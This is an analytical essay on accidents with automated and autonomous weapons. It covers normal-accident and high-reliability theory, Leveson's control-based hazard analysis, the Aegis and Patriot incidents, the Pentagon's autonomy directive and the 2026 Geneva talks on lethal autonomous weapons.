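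Sagan searched military records for near misses and found more than the good safety record suggested. Several occurred during the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962 a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which was connected to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it gave the signal for fighters armed with nuclear missiles to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

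Three days later, operators at a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite happened to come over the horizon. Nobody discovered the mistake until the predicted impact time had passed without an explosion.

Both cases resemble normal accidents, because small faults combined in ways nobody had planned for, and in Duluth a safeguard against sabotage started the trouble. In the second case, in 1962, test data became mixed up with a live warning, and the same thing happened at NORAD in November 1979 on different equipment. An organisation that learned as well as the carriers did might have separated tests from live operations long before 1979.

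Sagan thought politics explained part of this failure. An officer who reports a near miss may damage his career or embarrass his service, so organisations tend to hide mistakes, or to blame an operator and leave the design unchanged. The seaman on the Carl Vinson was honoured with a ceremony, but a commander who reported that his unit had nearly launched nuclear-armed fighters by mistake was unlikely to be treated the same way.

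La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that his group had never claimed good organisation could prevent all accidents. They had described how some organisations achieved unusually good safety records, without claiming that the same habits would be enough everywhere. On this view the two theories are complementary, since his group's work explains how people keep the danger small even though, as the other theory explains, it never disappears.

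The reply is fair, but it makes high-reliability theory less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe. A record much better than expected is a great success for most purposes, but a nuclear force needs to know whether its yearly risk of disaster is one in 100 or one in a million, and watching how well its people work can't show which. Sagan's evidence is also inconclusive, because something stopped the accident in every one of his cases. Like Goldsboro, they can be read as showing either that safeguards were fragile or that they worked.

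### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on independently written programs, thinks both camps treat safety as if it were reliability. She and her colleagues make this argument in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it doesn't cause unacceptable harm. Its safety depends on how the parts work together and on whether the specification was right.

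A gun that always jams is unreliable but safe for bystanders. A drone that always hits whatever its software labels as a tank is reliable, but if the software mislabels a bus as a tank, better steering makes the passengers more likely to die. Making each part more reliable, or adding spares, doesn't help prevent this kind of accident.

Leveson instead treats an accident as a failure of control. Every hazardous system has controllers, such as commanders, operators and computers, that give commands and get information back. Each acts on a model of the situation, held in a person's head or a computer's memory. Accidents happen when a command is unsafe in the actual situation, often because the controller's model is out of date. The analyst therefore lists the commands and asks how each could be unsafe.

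A hypothetical drone searches an area for enemy radars and dives into one. A commander sets the area, an operator can call off the attack by radio, and the drone's computer decides when to dive.

| Command | Unsafe if missing | Unsafe if given | Unsafe if late or in force too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander: "search this area" | Drone searches an old area left in its memory | Area includes a civilian airport with its own radar | Order still applies after friendly troops move in |
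| Operator: "abort" | Drone attacks a radar that friendly troops have captured | Drone turns away and crashes on a village | Message arrives after the dive has begun |
| Computer: "dive" | Drone flies on past its area | Drone hits the airport radar | Drone attacks after a ceasefire |

The analyst then works backwards from each cell. Suppose friendly troops capture the radar and tell headquarters, but the operator's screen still shows the old front line, with no indication of when it was last updated. The operator therefore sees no reason to abort. Nothing has broken, so a search for faulty parts would miss the problem.

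The analysis also suggests a different design, in which the drone could attack only if it has received permission within the last two minutes, rather than attacking unless it receives an abort message. A broken link would then stop the attack. If jamming cuts the link on 30% of missions and one mission in 100 needs to be called off, the original design makes about three attacks per 1,000 missions that the operator tried to stop. The new design makes almost none, but abandons about 300 missions. An army that buys autonomous drones to carry out those 300 missions will probably choose the original design.

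Leveson's method has had some success with real weapons. Analysts applied it to the American ballistic missile defence system just before its planned deployment, looking for ways the system could launch an interceptor by mistake. By Leveson's account, they found so many that the government delayed deployment and testing for six months. This is encouraging, but the account comes from the method's inventor, and nobody knows how many of those launches would have happened.

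The method doesn't estimate probabilities, and Leveson doubts that anyone can estimate them meaningfully for software. Its results also depend on the analysts' imagination. The analysts can specify that the drone must not attack civilian radars, but they still need a recogniser that can tell civilian radars from military ones. So the method seems most useful against accidents like the Tornado's, where the information that would have prevented the shot existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

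### Operators who arrive too late

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces military accidents back further still, to the contracts under which companies develop the software. He examined three accidents with American systems: the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 and the collision of the USS John McCain. His fourth case was a success, the software the US Air Force used to plan the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. He used declassified documents, archived technical discussions and interviews to follow the chain of decisions in each case, and asked whether his explanation fitted better than normal accident theory or high reliability theory.

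The Pentagon traditionally bought software by the waterfall method, in which officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. According to one study of military aviation mishaps that Ding cites, 70 to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage, before any operator has tried the system.

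This affects safety in three ways. First, displays and controls may be confusing. According to Hawley, an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Second, developers don't learn how people will use the system. Patriot's developers assumed that nobody would run a battery for days, but soldiers at Dhahran did. Third, when operators find a danger, it may be too late to remove it.

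The McCain's crew regularly disabled their navigation system's touch screen to avoid turning the rudder by accident. Partly because he didn't understand some of the automatic functions, the captain had got used to a backup mode that removed built-in safeguards. In high-reliability theory, an experienced crew's freedom to depart from procedure is a strength, but here it made the collision more likely. After the collision, which killed ten sailors, the Navy surveyed its crews and learned that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

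In Kabul the Air Force used software from its own team, Kessel Run, which builds programs in small steps with constant feedback from users. When the number of flights overwhelmed the planning tool, the team fixed it within 12 hours. The operation moved more than 120,000 people.

Ding's explanation is plausible for each accident, but his cases can't show how much late feedback raises the risk. The waterfall method was standard, so most systems that avoided such accidents came from it too. If 90% of comparable American systems were developed that way and the method had no effect on safety, there would still be a 73% chance that three randomly chosen accidents all involved it. The Kabul case helps only a little because, as Ding acknowledges, it covers one mission, and a planning error there would have had milder consequences, such as an aircraft taking off without a tanker to refuel it. He also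 doubts that continuous updates suit nuclear command systems, where engineers may need to settle the requirements first.

### Aegis and Patriot

Two of these cases involve air defence systems from different services. The Navy uses Aegis on cruisers and destroyers to track aircraft and missiles, and it can fire at them automatically. The Vincennes had Aegis when it shot down the Iranian airliner. The accidents don't support a neat contrast between a service that had found a way to run such a system safely and one that had not.

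The Navy whose carriers impressed the researchers also operated the Vincennes and the McCain. Good habits in one part of a service evidently don't spread to the rest by themselves. According to a Newsweek investigation that *Machine Failing* cites, the Vincennes' tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen. The Patriot crews of 2003 were inexperienced too.

The developers of both systems used the waterfall method. Matt Jaffe, an engineer on Aegis in the 1970s, had served on ships with its forerunners and argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, operators in combat had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on paper. The Navy reviewed the software requirements in one meeting of a few hours. GAO later found that crews in Aegis tests could often predict when and from where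 the test threats would come.

Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking aircraft might. In one reconstruction, the error came from a change of track number. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new number and attached the old one to a Navy aircraft that was coming in to land, so a sailor who asked about the old number got the Navy aircraft's altitude. With the Tornado, by contrast, the Patriot's computer was wrong and the crew believed it.

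A single remedy is therefore unlikely to suit both cases. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over firing, which makes sense when the computer makes the mistake. The Vincennes crew already had control, but they needed the computer to present its correct information more clearly, and perhaps to warn them that their report contradicted it.

The death tolls, 290 for Aegis and three for Patriot, don't show which service was safer. An airliner holds far more people than a fighter, and a fair comparison would require the number of friendly and civilian aircraft that each system tracked at wartime readiness.

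### Whether automation could reduce total harm

The Vincennes case suggests that some people would be alive if a computer had been able to overrule its operators. Larry Lewis makes a more careful version of this argument in *Redefining Human Control* (2018), written for the Center for Naval Analyses. He had studied incidents in which American forces harmed civilians, and misidentification was a leading cause. Often the people who fired had made the mistake. He therefore wanted human control spread over the whole process of planning and carrying out an attack, with machines helping where people do badly.

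*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) suggests that software could warn a crew that civilians have entered the target area since the last assessment, that it may be looking at the wrong building, or that a roof has a red cross on it. A false alarm in this role usually causes only a delay. The danger is that crews come to treat the absence of a warning as permission to attack.

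Automation that overrules people has worked in military aviation. Since 2014, many American F-16 fighters have carried software that takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, for instance because the pilot has passed out. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots. But its task is unusually clear, because it uses data on the aircraft's position and the height of the ground, and flying into a hillside is practically always a mistake. An automated weapon has to identify legitimate targets, which are much harder to define than an imminent crash.

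Researchers could test whether automation reduces harm by giving human crews and an automatic system the same simulated engagements, some with civilians or friendly forces in unusual places, and counting the mistakes. If crews attack the wrong target in 1% of engagements and the system does so in 0.4%, about 3,000 engagements for each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Simulators could run that many. The test should also count people killed by attackers that the defenders failed to stop, because otherwise a system that never fires would get a perfect score.

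But total harm also depends on the number of attacks. If automation makes attacks so much easier that an army carries out 3,000 instead of 1,000, wrong attacks rise from 10 to 12 even though the error rate falls from 1% to 0.4%. A trial of this size also can't rule out a rare flaw that all copies share, so Lewis could be right about the typical attack and an army could still face a larger risk of many wrong attacks at once. Using automation as an extra check on human decisions avoids most of this problem, because if the check failed, people would still do roughly what they do now, provided they hadn't stopped looking for themselves.

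### What kinds of rules can do

Rules can require armed forces to use these methods even when speed or cost tempts them not to. The main kinds bear on different premises of the argument for accidental catastrophe:

| Rule | Premise it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on time, area and targets | A failing weapon does harm until something stops it | Wrong attacks inside the limits |
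| Realistic testing | Complex systems fail in unforeseen ways | Conditions nobody thought to test |
| Ability to deactivate | A failing weapon does harm until something stops it | Failures that nobody notices, or that cut the link |
| Clear displays and trained operators | Safeguards fail too | Decisions with too little time or information |
| Agreements between rivals | Rivalry multiplies the harm | Cheating, and states that refuse to join |

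Limits seem the most dependable of these because they don't require anyone to foresee the particular failure. A drone that must stop after 30 minutes will stop whether its software has mistaken buses for tanks or tractors for radars. A limit's dependability depends on what enforces it. A battery that runs down is more dependable than a timer in the targeting computer, but it won't keep the drone inside its permitted area if an enemy sends false satellite signals.

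### The American directive

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons contains nearly all these kinds of rules. The details below come from the January 2023 version, which was due for an update by early September 2026.

Besides the limits on time and area, the directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. After a software change, engineers must retest the critical safety features. This addresses the kind of mistake behind Dhahran, where an improvement to one part of the program caused the failure. The controls must be understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These are sensible responses to the Patriot accidents, although a shutdown procedure helps only if someone recognises that the system should be shut down.

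Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before deployment. The first review comes at about the stage when Ding thinks most of the dangerous decisions are made. It doesn't guarantee operators a say, since the reviewers are senior officials.

A supervised weapon that defends a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks doesn't need the senior review if it targets equipment such as missiles. The Pentagon has a reasonable case for this exception, since such defences are familiar and troops may die without them. But Patriot and Aegis are familiar defences that do much the same work, and they killed the people in the Tornado and on Flight 655. In cases of urgent military need, when untested weapons are most tempting, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, though not the legal review.

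### The text agreed in Geneva

An American directive can't stop another country from using a less careful design. International rules could in principle, and governments have been discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts finished its latest three years of work with a report dated 4 September 2026.

The report sets out what a future agreement might contain, but it isn't binding. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

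According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the Geneva definition in paragraph 25 covers weapons and other components "operating together" that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to fall under it even while its crew approves every shot. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, depends on intended use.

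The chair also explained an exclusion for a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation. If they choose only a category and the system decides which members to attack, the exclusion doesn't apply. A Harpy looking for any enemy radar in a region would count as autonomous on this reading. The drones in Zaporizhzhia remain a borderline case.

EJIL: Talk! notes that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested parts that the weapon needs to work, while the new wording could include a distant sensor that merely might supply data for an attack. This breadth is attractive for preventing accidents, because reviewing each part by itself can miss a dangerous combination. But in a network that connects different sensors and weapons as the battle changes, nobody can list all the combinations in advance, let alone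 test them.

An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (December 2025), called for users to restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. These limits cover most of what determines how much damage a weapon can do. Under the draft, a weapon also must not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. This would help keep a weapon in combat the same as when it passed its tests.

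Delegations changed the text until the last night. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had praised the definition in the July draft and urged states not to weaken it or the draft's prohibitions. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the final text's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, but reported that Russia, the United States and others had weakened other provisions. The final version dropped references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

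Some of these losses matter more for accidents than others. If Leveson is right, a reference to reliability would have done little for safety. Leaving out design and development seems more serious, because rules that apply only when a commander uses a weapon take effect after the choices that Ding worries about have been made. A seminar description on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, makes a similar point about procurement, when buyers specify how people and machines will work together.

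During the talks, one delegation noted that "predictable" and "explainable" have separate technical meanings, according to another unofficial UN transcript. It wanted weapons to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgment, and it wanted the word "realistic" put back before "simulations". Realism matters because the Air Force could have simulated any number of flights over Nevada without learning about the date line problem.

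Even the firmer parts of the text may require little that is new. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations and that words such as "must" referred only to duties each state already had. Turkey also said that human control does not mean constant direct control of a weapon.

### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters halfway through the conference, up from the 76 that Human Rights Watch had reported in September. But the United States, Russia and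 Israel opposed the proposal, and the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

Early on 21 November the conference agreed on a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto.

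So far the conference has produced a timetable but no new limits on weapons. This leaves the premise about rivalry almost unchanged until at least 2028, because a government that fears its rival will deploy faster weapons gets no assurance from a process the rival can block.

A binding treaty would help more, but only if governments could tell whether others were keeping to it. Turkey insisted that the September text should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Without these, an inspector could hardly confirm that a drone's software will break off an attack after 30 minutes, and an owner could remove that limit with an update just before a war. Physical limits are easier to check. An inspector can measure a fuel tank or count the missiles under a wing, and fitting a larger tank or more missiles takes longer than changing code.
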